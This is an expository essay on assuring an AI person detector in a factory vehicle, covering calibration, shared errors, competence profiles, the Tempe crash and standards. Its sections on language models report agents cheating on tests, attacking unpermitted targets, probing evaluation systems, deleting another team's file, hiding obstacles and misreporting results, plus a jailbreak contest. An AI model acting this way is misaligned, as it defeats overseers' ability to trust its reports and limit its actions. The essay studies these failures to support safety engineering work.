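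Other changes are hostile, made by an attacker who searches for the alteration that does the most damage. An average error rate is little use here, because the attacker chooses the input. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only natural changes, and they warn that an image designed to fool both the detector and their monitor might succeed.

For the vehicle, a smear on the lens is a more likely problem than a jacket with an adversarial pattern. If the engineers leave hostile changes out of the argument, they should give the reason, for example that only staff can enter the building. They cannot treat untested conditions as covered just because they lie between tested ones. If the network detects a worker at four metres and at six, an engineer may reasonably expect it to detect one at five, but the two results do not establish that it will.

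### Confidence scores that are not probabilities

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. The score comes from a formula that maps the network's raw output into that range. Training pushes the score towards 1 for labelled people and towards 0 for everything else, but standard training does not guarantee that boxes with a score of 0.95 will contain a person 95% of the time.

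A detector is calibrated when its scores match the share of its predictions that are correct, which someone has to count afterwards. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The invented figures below show how a perception tester might check calibration for the vehicle. In each condition, the detector has drawn 600 boxes with scores above its threshold.

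| Average score | Boxes in each condition | Correct by day | Correct on the night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 84 (42%) |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 112 (56%) |
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 156 (78%) |

By day the scores are calibrated. On the night shift they are too high by 13, 19 and 17 percentage points. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of boxes in each row:

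(200 × 13 + 200 × 19 + 200 × 17) / 600 ≈ 16 percentage points.

The table leaves out everyone for whom the detector drew no box. Suppose the night images contain 440 people. The 352 correct boxes account for 80% of them. The other 88 people have no score to calibrate, and they matter most for a vehicle that has to stop.

Overconfidence is an old finding. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) recounts how Guo and colleagues introduced the modern form of this error measure and concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the scores fit a set of held-out images. The problem persists in newer detectors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that a 3D object detector was overconfident until the researchers corrected its scores.

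Such corrections work best on images like the ones used to make them. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, the standard methods performed worse when conditions changed. A successful correction also improves only the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a fog experiment in which recalibration made the scores match the detector's accuracy more closely, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air.

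Adelard advises against treating any confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This is the right rule for safety arguments, because calibration is likely to fail in the conditions that worry engineers. They must not conclude from a score of 0.95 that the chance of error is 5%, let alone use that figure to calculate the failure rate for a SIL. The advice is a little too strict as a description of confidence values, since the daytime scores in the table do carry information.

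### Errors that models share

Engineers often protect a safety function with redundancy, in which two channels do the same job and the function fails only if both channels fail. The benefit depends on the channels failing independently. If two networks each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If half of each network's misses are instead the same people, perhaps those who kneel behind loads, both networks miss about one person in 200, which is 50 times as many.

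Networks trained on similar data are likely to share errors because the same cases were rare or missing in their training data. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* had various designs, but all were trained on the same street scenes, from the CityPersons dataset, and all had trouble with aligned legs and hidden lower bodies. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their posture test with OWLv2, which works differently from YOLO11s and finds objects that match a written description. OWLv2 lost about 15 points, compared with 17 for YOLO11s, but in the smaller group of uncrowded figures its uncertainty range included zero loss. Neither study reports how often two detectors missed the same person, and an engineer needs that figure to argue that redundancy makes a system safer.

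Adding more copies of one design may not help much. A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks of the same kind. In *Query2Uncertainty*, the ensemble was less accurate than the single network, and both were overconfident. Adelard suggests that training on different subsets of the data, or in a different order, may provide some diversity, but says the effect is unpredictable. It expects a team to need systems that differ more if the requirements are incomplete or the training data is wrong.

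If the vehicle's engineers added a second downloaded detector, they could not multiply the two miss rates to get a combined rate without evidence that the errors were independent. Successive images from one camera raise the same problem, since ten images of a motionless kneeling worker do not give the network ten independent chances to detect the worker. The laser scanner is a better complement to the network because it works on a different principle, but neither can detect someone hidden behind a stack of pallets.

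### Retraining and suppliers' updates

Retraining can alter parameters throughout a network, whereas engineers who correct conventional software can usually work out which functions the correction affects and retest those. According to Adelard, even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result, and engineers should expect any change to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

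Retraining a network can make it worse at detecting some people even when its average performance improves. Suppose a team adds pictures of kneeling people to the training data and retrains the network that a vehicle uses to detect people. The old network missed 50 of the 1,000 people in the test set, and the new one misses 30. If the old network found 20 of those 30, such as workers carrying ladders, then the vehicle has become more dangerous for them. The tester can discover this only by comparing the two networks' results person by person.

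Customers face the same problem when a supplier makes an update they had no part in. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports testing a new OpenAI language model before its release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked targets that the exercise did not permit, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer would see. Still, a customer who assumed that the newer version behaved better would have been wrong on this measure.

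Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Adelard considers it likely that any change to the data, the model or the training process will require the team to fully revalidate the trained model. A new camera can also make the old test images unsuitable. If the team downloads a model, it decides when to replace the file, but if the product uses a model over the internet, the supplier may be able to change the model when nobody at the factory expects it.

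### Fluent false statements

A language model could not reasonably control the vehicle's brakes, but it may well be used in supporting work. The factory might use one to describe incidents from camera footage. The engineers might delegate the detector's testing to an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task.

Language models produce text by choosing likely continuations of the preceding text. A likely statement is often true, but the model can write a false one just as fluently. Adelard says that developers cannot in general eradicate this behaviour, known as hallucination, and that designers must make the wider system catch it. It also warns that people tend to credit a fluent model with an understanding of the subject that it lacks.

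*iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) tested vision-language models on videos of industrial work. One video showed someone operating a forklift incorrectly, a heavy load carried unsafely and a person escaping from danger. Ovis2-8B, one of the best models in the test, correctly identified the unsafe load, but it did not mention the escape and wrongly reported a person walking on a moving conveyor belt. The model is small by the standards of late 2026, so this example illustrates the kind of error, not how often current models make it.

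In an incident log, the false entry "a person walked on the conveyor belt" looks as credible as the true entry next to it. The log also omits the event that the vehicle's engineers would most want to know about, and nothing in it shows that an event is missing. An engineer writing a safety argument therefore cannot treat detail or fluency as evidence that a description is true, or a tidy log as evidence that there were no near misses.

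### Sensitivity to wording

Language models respond to the exact words of an instruction, and engineers cannot predict the effect of a new phrase as they could that of a new setting in conventional software. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Under the mildest instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%.

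That is a large improvement from wording alone. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under the strict instructions. The total of 1,518 attempts implies one attempt per model, exercise and set of instructions, so the increase in any single model may be chance. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, with models searching the internet less and probing the system that ran the exercises more.

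Hostile wording can also make a model fail. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to bypass the safeguards of 26 models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's report, records 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Among the models it ranked, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Even a 0.3% rate gives little protection against someone who can try a thousand times, because about three of those attempts would succeed on average.

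The vehicle's engineers might instruct an agent never to alter the test images. This is worth doing, since clear instructions evidently help, but in the safety argument they cannot treat the instruction as a guarantee that the agent will comply. If the images must stay unaltered, the agent should not have permission to change them.

### Unreported obstacles and task cheating

Developers train many agents by rewarding completed tasks. This training can also reward shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. The agent may then hide a problem, or work around it in a way nobody wanted, where a careful engineer would have stopped and reported it.

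AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an exercise that nobody could solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. Instead of reporting this, which AISI needed to know, the model kept trying to get round the obstacle. It eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

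Gray Swan publishes current rates for more ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The table's figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker.

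| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is very wide, so the choice of model matters greatly. Even the best rate, 0.8%, is high by the standards of functional safety. If an agent did one such task an hour and all its cheating was dangerous, that rate would be 800 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Most cheating would not injure anyone, and the rate for an engineer's own tasks could be higher or lower than in these 25 scenarios.

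Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss it either.

Suppose the vehicle's engineers tell an agent to run the detector on 5,000 images and get the detection rate above 99%. Forty of the images will not open, and in another hundred the network misses a person. An agent that drops all 140 without saying so can report 100%, and its report will look like one from a successful test. The safety argument therefore cannot use an agent's statement that the tests passed as evidence that the agent ran them as specified. Cheating can also inflate the published scores that a team uses to choose a model. In Kouremetis's exercises, the models passed 41.5% under the mildest instructions but solved only 26.1% without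 cheating.

### What better models have changed

Developers can evidently reduce some of these failures. Cheating is the clearest case, since some current agents cheat in about 1% of runs and others in more than half. AISI found no clear trend between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more. A team therefore has to look up the rate for the particular model rather than infer it from the model's other achievements. Known corrections also reduce overconfidence on familiar images, and broader training data should reduce the number of postures and lighting conditions that a person detector handles badly.

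Other limits would remain in a much better model because they come from learning from examples. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs. Training produces one of these rules, and retraining may produce another. A larger dataset leaves fewer situations in which the disagreement matters, but engineers cannot tell which situations remain by inspecting the network. A model may therefore get good results by relying on an accidental cue, and a model calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated on another.

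Shared errors could even become more common as models improve, if more products are built on the same few large models. Two suppliers might then sell the vehicle's manufacturer differently named detectors derived from the same model. Before counting the detectors as separate channels, the engineers would have to ask both suppliers which models they had built on, and a supplier that had downloaded its base model might not know where that model came from.

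## The knowledge and skills each role needs

Someone needs some knowledge of machine learning to think of asking two suppliers whether their detectors come from the same model, and some knowledge of safety engineering to use the answer in an argument about redundancy. A company can employ people with each kind of knowledge and still have nobody who combines the two.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

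On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, supervised by one employee in the driver's seat. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that ATG employed over 1,000 people but had neither a safety division nor a dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had to do that job as well, without experience in safety management.

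The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified the person as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it ignored the object's earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. ATG knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its course for vehicle operators taught them to watch for jaywalkers. The people who trained the operators had planned for a hazard that the software's designers had left out, which is the kind of omission that hazard analysis is supposed to catch.

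Other decisions had removed layers of protection. ATG had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference with its own system. When ATG's software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm and relied on the operator to act. About five months before the crash, ATG had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Each decision had a practical reason, but a safety manager would have had to ask what protection remained after all of them.

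The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had completed the training and understood the system, so lack of knowledge was not a factor. But supervisors rarely reviewed videos from the operator-facing cameras, and the investigators concluded that ATG's inadequate safety culture contributed to the distraction. They did not establish that an experienced safety manager would have prevented the death. After the crash, ATG set up a separate safety department under someone with a long career in safety management, so it evidently thought it had lacked that expertise.

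### How common the gap is

Practitioners already saw the problem in the year of the crash. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries, and 29 expected machine learning in safety-critical applications to become important to their organisations. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed 124 safety practitioners and found that they considered the standards and methods of the time largely inadequate for technologies such as machine learning.

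Later interviews have found that different kinds of engineer have difficulty working together. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations and found little shared understanding of how to coordinate data scientists and software engineers. Those two groups have more in common with each other than either has with safety engineers. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) introduced machine learning practitioners to two established methods of failure and hazard analysis. None of the participants had expertise in safety or reliability engineering, though one study can't show how common that is in the profession.

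Part of the gap comes from a lack of agreed methods, which training alone cannot fix. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies, which revealed requirements problems that seriously affected safety assurance. The ten interviewees in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) had trouble specifying what data a model needed and how to check the model during operation. Safety standards gave them little guidance on either.

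The most useful recent study for the vehicle's engineers is a small one, *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with ten engineers at a car manufacturer about data leakage. Leakage occurs when training and test data overlap, which makes the test scores too high. People in every role gave similar basic definitions, but the machine learning engineers thought of leakage as a mistake in splitting the data, while design and verification engineers thought about whether the data represented road conditions. They usually noticed leakage because a result looked odd, and they relied mostly on experience and knowledge shared by colleagues to prevent it. Two engineers on the vehicle project could therefore agree that the test set was sound but mean different things by "sound".

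Broader surveys suggest that training is still lacking. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that awareness had grown but limited training remained a substantial barrier. Responsible AI includes much besides physical safety, so this evidence is indirect. In a 2025 survey of the process industries by the software vendor Sphera, reported by IT Brief UK, a third of organisations said they lacked the in-house expertise to use AI effectively, though Sphera has an interest in that answer. All these studies relied on what people said about their work, and none tested whether a safety engineer could find a flaw in a detector's test results.

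### What the published skill lists contain

Osborne and Nicholson, at the University of York, searched for guidance on the skills that new technologies such as machine learning require. Of the 42 documents they read, 20 contained anything relevant. They concluded in *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology* (about 2022) that nobody could yet say with confidence what competence looks like. York's research programme asked the teams on its demonstration projects every quarter what knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required, and most could not answer even with help.

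Critical thinking is one need that Osborne and Nicholson identify clearly, because engineers without a suitable standard to follow have to justify their own choices. They also cite research that puts the half-life of skills at about five years, or two and a half for more technical skills.

The IET guide is organised around ten topics that a safety case for AI should address: hazard analysis, specification and architecture, data, machine learning, verification and validation, security, algorithmic behaviour, human factors, maintenance and operation, and law and ethics. A manager can check a team for gaps by naming the person responsible for each topic. The guide also says that organisations need knowledge of security, AI, functional safety and the operating environment. It says they should decide what level each role requires, but does not suggest levels.

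Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator ONR concentrates on operators and collects six kinds of literacy from earlier publications:

| Literacy | What the operator needs it for |
|---|---|
| Digital | Using modern technology and resolving problems with it |
| Computational | Following how algorithms, software and hardware process information |
| AI and data | Knowing how AI can fail, and judging the quality of its data |
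| Linguistic | Noticing ambiguity, especially when working with language models |
| Ethical | Recognising questions of fairness, transparency and accountability |
| Nuclear and application context | Understanding the task well enough to do it without the AI |

The last row is the most demanding and probably the most valuable, because an operator who could not do the task is unlikely to notice a plausible wrong answer. Adelard does not consider the list final and names operators' competences as a subject for further research.

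The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), an international framework for describing digital work, focuses more on who is responsible for what than on knowledge. It divides AI assurance among people who build and run systems, people who set the rules, people who help staff adapt, and independent auditors, and it requires these roles to be kept separate. Each role combines skills, which are the tasks a person is responsible for, with enough "literacy" in the other fields to work with colleagues.

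SFIA's *Safety engineering* entry describes the skill at levels 2 to 6. At level 2, a person helps collect evidence under supervision. At level 5, they specify system architectures for defined safety levels, and at level 6 they take full responsibility for hazard analysis. The entry does not mention AI, so an engineer could reach level 6 without having examined a training set.

ANSI's B11.TR10, *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020), a technical report for the US machinery industry, comes closest to the vehicle team's problem. According to its abstract, it offers guidance on communication between two groups. Functional safety staff know the machine's hazards and how to reduce the risk. Data scientists and programmers understand what the AI can and cannot do but may know nothing about the machine. This division is realistic, but it leaves open who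 decides when the two groups disagree.

### The safety engineer and the machine learning engineer

None of these lists profiles every role on a project like the factory vehicle, but a manufacturer can use them and the known failures of AI components to draw up a minimum profile for each role.

The safety engineer needs the traditional knowledge of hazards, safety integrity levels and safety arguments. The IET guide adds an understanding of the AI technology's limitations. For the vehicle, that includes knowing that the network can miss a person without any sign of failure and that a test score may not hold under different lighting. The engineer must also be able to turn a hazard into a request that the machine learning engineer can act on. For the hazard of hitting someone who is kneeling, the request would be to measure how often the network misses kneeling people at each distance from which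 the vehicle can still stop. Good evidence of competence would be an earlier safety argument in which the engineer narrowed a claim because the test data did not support it.

The machine learning engineer must know how the detector's data, scores and training affect its errors, and what happens in the vehicle after an error. The IET guide points out that a badly tuned algorithm can put extra demand on another safety system. For example, if the engineer sets the detector's threshold too high, the laser scanner has to detect people the camera should have detected earlier. The engineer must be able to search deliberately for weaknesses, report results separately for each important condition, and record the model and data so someone else can repeat the test. An assessor could check the records by asking a colleague to rerun an old test from them alone and compare the figures.

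### The domain expert and the system architect

The domain expert on the vehicle project might be a shift supervisor who has worked in the factory for years. They must know how people really move around the floor, including shortcuts that aren't in the written procedures. They need to know only a little about machine learning, mainly that the network may handle a situation badly if its training examples don't include it. They must be able to list the situations that matter and notice which ones are missing from the test images. The team can compare the expert's list with near-miss reports and what it sees during a night shift.

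Getting this knowledge out of people is hard. The IET guide warns that a discipline can absorb the lessons of past errors so deeply that its members no longer recognise them explicitly. A supervisor may not think to mention that workers kneel behind pallets, because everyone in the factory knows it. An engineer is more likely to learn this by walking the route with the supervisor than by sending a questionnaire.

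The system architect decides how much the vehicle's safety depends on the network. The architect needs to know about sensors, braking and redundancy, and how two networks can both fail to detect the same person. The architect must also be able to work out what the vehicle does if the network gives a wrong output, a late output or none, and what protects people in each case. At ATG, an architect with this skill could have stated which protection the company lost when it disabled the factory-fitted braking, and what replaced it.

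The architect is also partly responsible for security and should keep a list of the vehicle's software components with their versions and origins. Without this list, the team may not realise that a newly published vulnerability affects the downloaded detector. To show competence, the architect could present an earlier design and the results of tests in which someone deliberately made a component fail.

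### The operator and the accountable manager

The sources differ on how much an operator must know. According to the IET guide, some users need to understand the principles behind the safety case, while others need only the limits on use, which a manual can give them. Adelard says operators should be able to do the AI's task themselves. The IET guide's lower requirement is enough for most of the factory's staff, who must know how to stop the vehicle and that it must not run when half the lamps are out. The supervisor who decides whether to restart it after an unexplained stop needs to know more, including which people the network tends to fail to detect.

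A trainer could test this by switching off some lamps without warning and watching whether the supervisor takes the vehicle out of service. One successful test would not be enough. ATG's operators had to pass a written test and a driving test, and the company still identified 18 who had broken its phone policy in the ten months or so before the crash. The NTSB also cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, so training cannot make an operator a reliable substitute for a missing scanner.

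The accountable manager approves the vehicle for use. This person must know what the safety argument claims, which assumptions it depends on and whether the people behind it are competent. They do not have to know how to train a network. They must have the ability and the authority to delay a delivery, pay for more tests and withdraw a vehicle from service. The IET guide also calls for a responsible person to make sure the system operates only in environments where it is known to work. Suitable evidence would be the record of an earlier decision to restrict or postpone a release, with the manager's own explanation.

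ATG's head of operations had authority, but had to weigh the risks of a testing programme while running it. Moving to one operator per car, for instance, let ATG increase its number of test vehicles. After the crash, ATG made its operational safety and training teams independent of development and testing. A small manufacturer may not be able to separate the jobs so completely, but it can at least have someone without a delivery target review the manager's decision.

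### Saying what is unknown and deciding against AI

People on an AI project must be able to state the limits of what anyone knows about the component, as well as their own limitations. "The detector may be less reliable at night" is too vague to act on. It would be better to say that the team has tested the detector on kneeling people during the day but not during the night shift, and will keep the vehicle parked at night until it knows the miss rate for those conditions. An assessor can ask for a list of such statements from a previous project and check whether the team acted on them.

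Sometimes the right conclusion is to leave the AI out. Adelard considers an AI system unlikely to meet the ALARP test if it offers only marginal benefits on some inputs, particularly if it brings significant new hazards. AI is also hard to justify if conventional equipment can do the job adequately and reliably. If the AI takes over a human task, but its failures or recovery from them would be far more dangerous than the task itself, the team may need more confidence in the AI than they can ever justify.

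These criteria do not rule out the vehicle's camera. It covers an area that the laser scanner does not, and Adelard accepts that adding AI to existing protection can bring a benefit, unless false alarms cancel that benefit. But the team has to compare the camera with a second scanner or a fenced route. The machine learning engineer is a poor choice to lead this comparison because they were hired to make the network work. The architect can lead it, provided the manager is willing to hear that the company does not need the network.

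### One expert or a team

The main argument for having one person who is expert in both safety and machine learning is that separate specialists can miss serious mistakes that involve both fields. Each may do good work by the standards of their own field while a false assumption passes from one to the other, as could happen with the two understandings of data leakage. Someone who understands both subjects does not depend on a colleague to raise the right question. The IET guide observes that people in safety engineering and AI have rarely had experience of each other's field. Osborne and Nicholson add that a team's competence depends on how its members interact as well as on their individual competence, and that people who do safety work often report to different managers.

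One reason to rely on a team is that few people have all the skills needed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses a five-part model of safety competence to argue that no single professional is strongest in every part, but that a team with complementary strengths can cover them all. Siddique concedes that some engineers become strong in several parts, often after years in one field before moving to another, but says that organisations cannot design their processes around finding them.

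Universities were not training many such people either. Osborne and Nicholson searched prospectuses in Britain, Europe and North America and found only two institutions that taught the safety of such technologies beyond an introductory level. One of them, York, had room for twenty postgraduates a year. There may well be more courses now, but a graduate would still need years of practice in both fields.

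A lone expert also has nobody who can check their work, and cannot follow SFIA's separation of builders from auditors. In pilot studies for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), though, four participants reported having several roles on the same project, which made it difficult to separate responsibilities clearly.

For most companies a team is the only realistic option, but supporters of a single expert are right that a team can miss problems when knowledge is split between its members. The person who writes the safety argument needs enough skill in machine learning to find a serious flaw in a test report, but does not need to be able to design a network. The machine learning engineer must know enough about the hazards to recognise which results the safety engineer needs to see. An employer should also assess the two together, for instance by telling them that the factory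 will change its lighting and asking them to agree which tests to repeat.

### A competence table for the factory vehicle

Three levels are enough for a small project. Someone who is aware of a subject recognises when it matters and knows whom to ask. A practitioner can do ordinary work in it without supervision and knows when to get help. An expert can deal with unfamiliar problems and judge other people's work. The manufacturer might set these requirements:

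| Subject | Safety engineer | Machine learning engineer | Domain expert | System architect | Operator | Accountable manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards and the safety argument | Expert | Aware | Aware | Practitioner | Aware | Practitioner |
| How trained networks fail | Practitioner | Expert | Aware | Practitioner | Aware | Aware |
| Test data and statistics | Practitioner | Expert | Aware | Aware | None | Aware |
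| Work on the factory floor | Aware | Aware | Expert | Aware | Practitioner | Aware |
| Sensors, braking and redundancy | Practitioner | Aware | None | Expert | Aware | Aware |
| Security and software versions | Aware | Practitioner | None | Practitioner | Aware | Aware |

Nobody on this team is a security expert, so the company would have to bring one in for unfamiliar problems.

Suppose the safety engineer has spent twelve years working with machine guards and laser scanners. An assessor checks the engineer's grasp of test data by handing over a report on the detector, which the machine learning engineer has trained further on video from the factory. The test set has 2,000 images with one person in each. The detector found 1,892 of the people, or 94.6%, and the safety engineer accepts this figure.

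An appendix to the test report, which lists the recordings the images came from, shows that 1,200 of the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, often less than a second apart. The detector found 1,188 of the people in those images (99%), but only 704 of the 800 people in the rest (88%). Only the second figure is much evidence of how well the network detects people it has not seen before, and it implies a miss rate of 12%, compared with 5.4% from the headline figure. The assessor records the engineer's competence in test data and statistics at the "aware" level, one below the requirement.

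Until the company closes the gap, an outside specialist reviews every claim that depends on the detector's test results and takes responsibility for the review. To close it, the safety engineer spends two months with the person who tests the detector, learning to divide the data by recording so that no recording supplies both training and test images. They also investigate individual misses together.

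The assessor then sets another exercise with a different flaw, because the engineer could spot a second case of leakage from memory. In this one, the tester has left out every image that the software could not open, and most of those came from the night shift. To pass, the engineer must find the omission, identify the claims it undermines and say what the remaining results support. An engineer who passes is a practitioner for this kind of detector until the network or camera changes, and must then be assessed again. If the engineer fails, the company can keep the outside reviewer or take the camera out of the safety argument and rely on scanners.

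## Choosing what to claim about the AI component

If a company cannot find anyone to judge the detector's test results, it can take the camera out of the safety argument only if something other than the network can stop the vehicle. The team therefore has to decide first, before collecting evidence, how much safety will depend on the AI, because that decision determines what the evidence must show.

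Suppose the manufacturer is considering three versions of the vehicle. In the first, the network counts pallets for the warehouse records and is not connected to the brakes. In the second, it slows the vehicle when someone approaches from the side, but the scanner can stop the vehicle without it. In the third, the vehicle passes the openings between the storage racks at full speed. Someone who steps out of an opening will be too close for the scanner to stop the vehicle in time, so only the network can prevent a collision. All three versions use the same downloaded file. If the network misses 12% of people, that is irrelevant in the first version, a nuisance in the second, where the scanner can still stop the vehicle, and unacceptable in the third.

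### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives engineers terms for deciding what to claim about an AI component. It grades the component by technology class, which describes how far existing safety methods can be applied to the AI, and by usage level, which describes how directly the AI can affect safety.

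Engineers can use existing functional safety standards to develop and review a class I component when it reflects a scientific relationship that people already understand. For example, a formula fitted to brake tests might predict stopping distance from load and speed. An engineer can compare the formula with the physics over the whole range of loads.

Existing standards do not fully cover a class II component, but the team can identify further methods to fill the gap. A small network that recognises one kind of floor marker under fixed lighting might be in class II, since the team can list the angles and distances that matter and test them all. For class III, existing standards are not enough and nobody has identified adequate further methods. A general-purpose language model that steered the vehicle from spoken instructions would be in this class.

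The person detector could be in class II or class III. For AI that cannot meet existing standards directly, ISO/IEC recommends choosing the properties the component needs, such as resilience to hostile inputs, and deriving acceptance criteria from them. If a team can do this convincingly for "detects people in this factory", the component is in class II. This is harder without the training data.

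There are six usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network triggers the brakes when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network reports a dirty lens, and a technician decides what to do |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the braking software |
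| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests extra tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network slows the vehicle early, so the scanner has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and prevented from affecting it | The network counts pallets on a separate computer |

The boundary between C and D is easy to get wrong. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. If hydrogen reaches 4% of the air, the level at which it can burn, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves. The researchers put their AI at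 level D because the shutdown does not depend on it.

Level C seems more accurate. The operators are supposed to act on the forecasts, and a falsely reassuring forecast could lead them to wait, leaving more leaks for the shutdown to handle. The shutdown would still work, but the safety argument has to account for how often it is needed.

TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) warns in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still treat it as a record of what the profession considers good practice. Ladkin also argues that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly, as a trained model that ordinary software consults for something like a prediction. That description fits the person detector, whose scores go to ordinary software, but not adaptive control, in which a network helps issue the commands and may keep learning while it does so. In the early 2000s,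 NASA tested such a system on a modified F-15 fighter, aiming to let the pilot keep control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

### What the new standards would accept

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the technology classes to set its scope. As of October 2025, the draft scope of Part 1 covers class I software, and covers class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs such software. A manufacturer could therefore claim a SIL for the computer that runs a class III network, but would have no basis in the standard for claiming one for the network. The draft of Part 3, on software, also mentions classes II and III but does not make clear whether it applies to them.

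TS 22440 is a technical specification that turns the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps to develop or verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Teams are meant to use TS 22440 alongside an existing functional safety standard.

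Neither the third edition of IEC 61508 nor the specification has been published in final form. The specification has the same title as ISO/IEC's 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for Part 3 of the specification closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft that October. If the third edition comes out in early 2027 as expected and the specification is late, teams with class II components will have a standard that depends on unpublished requirements.

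The vehicle's engineers can do little to change their network's class, but they can change its usage level by redesigning the vehicle. Flehmig and colleagues explain that existing methods of risk reduction are sufficient at level D. Moving the network out of the safety function is therefore more promising than waiting for a standard that covers the network.

### Claiming that failure can be tolerated

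Adelard considers it very unlikely that engineers can build enough confidence in an AI component alone. It therefore proposes three alternative claims about the whole system: failure of the AI can be tolerated, other parts of the system prevent the hazard, or the AI removes more risk than it adds. One system may need different claims for different hazards.

A team that claims failure can be tolerated has to show that the system stays safe whatever the AI outputs, without relying on anything to detect a wrong output. This requires knowing every possible output. Testing cannot establish that, because an untested input might produce something new. The limits therefore have to come from conventional engineering, such as a few lines of ordinary software that cap a number or a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far.

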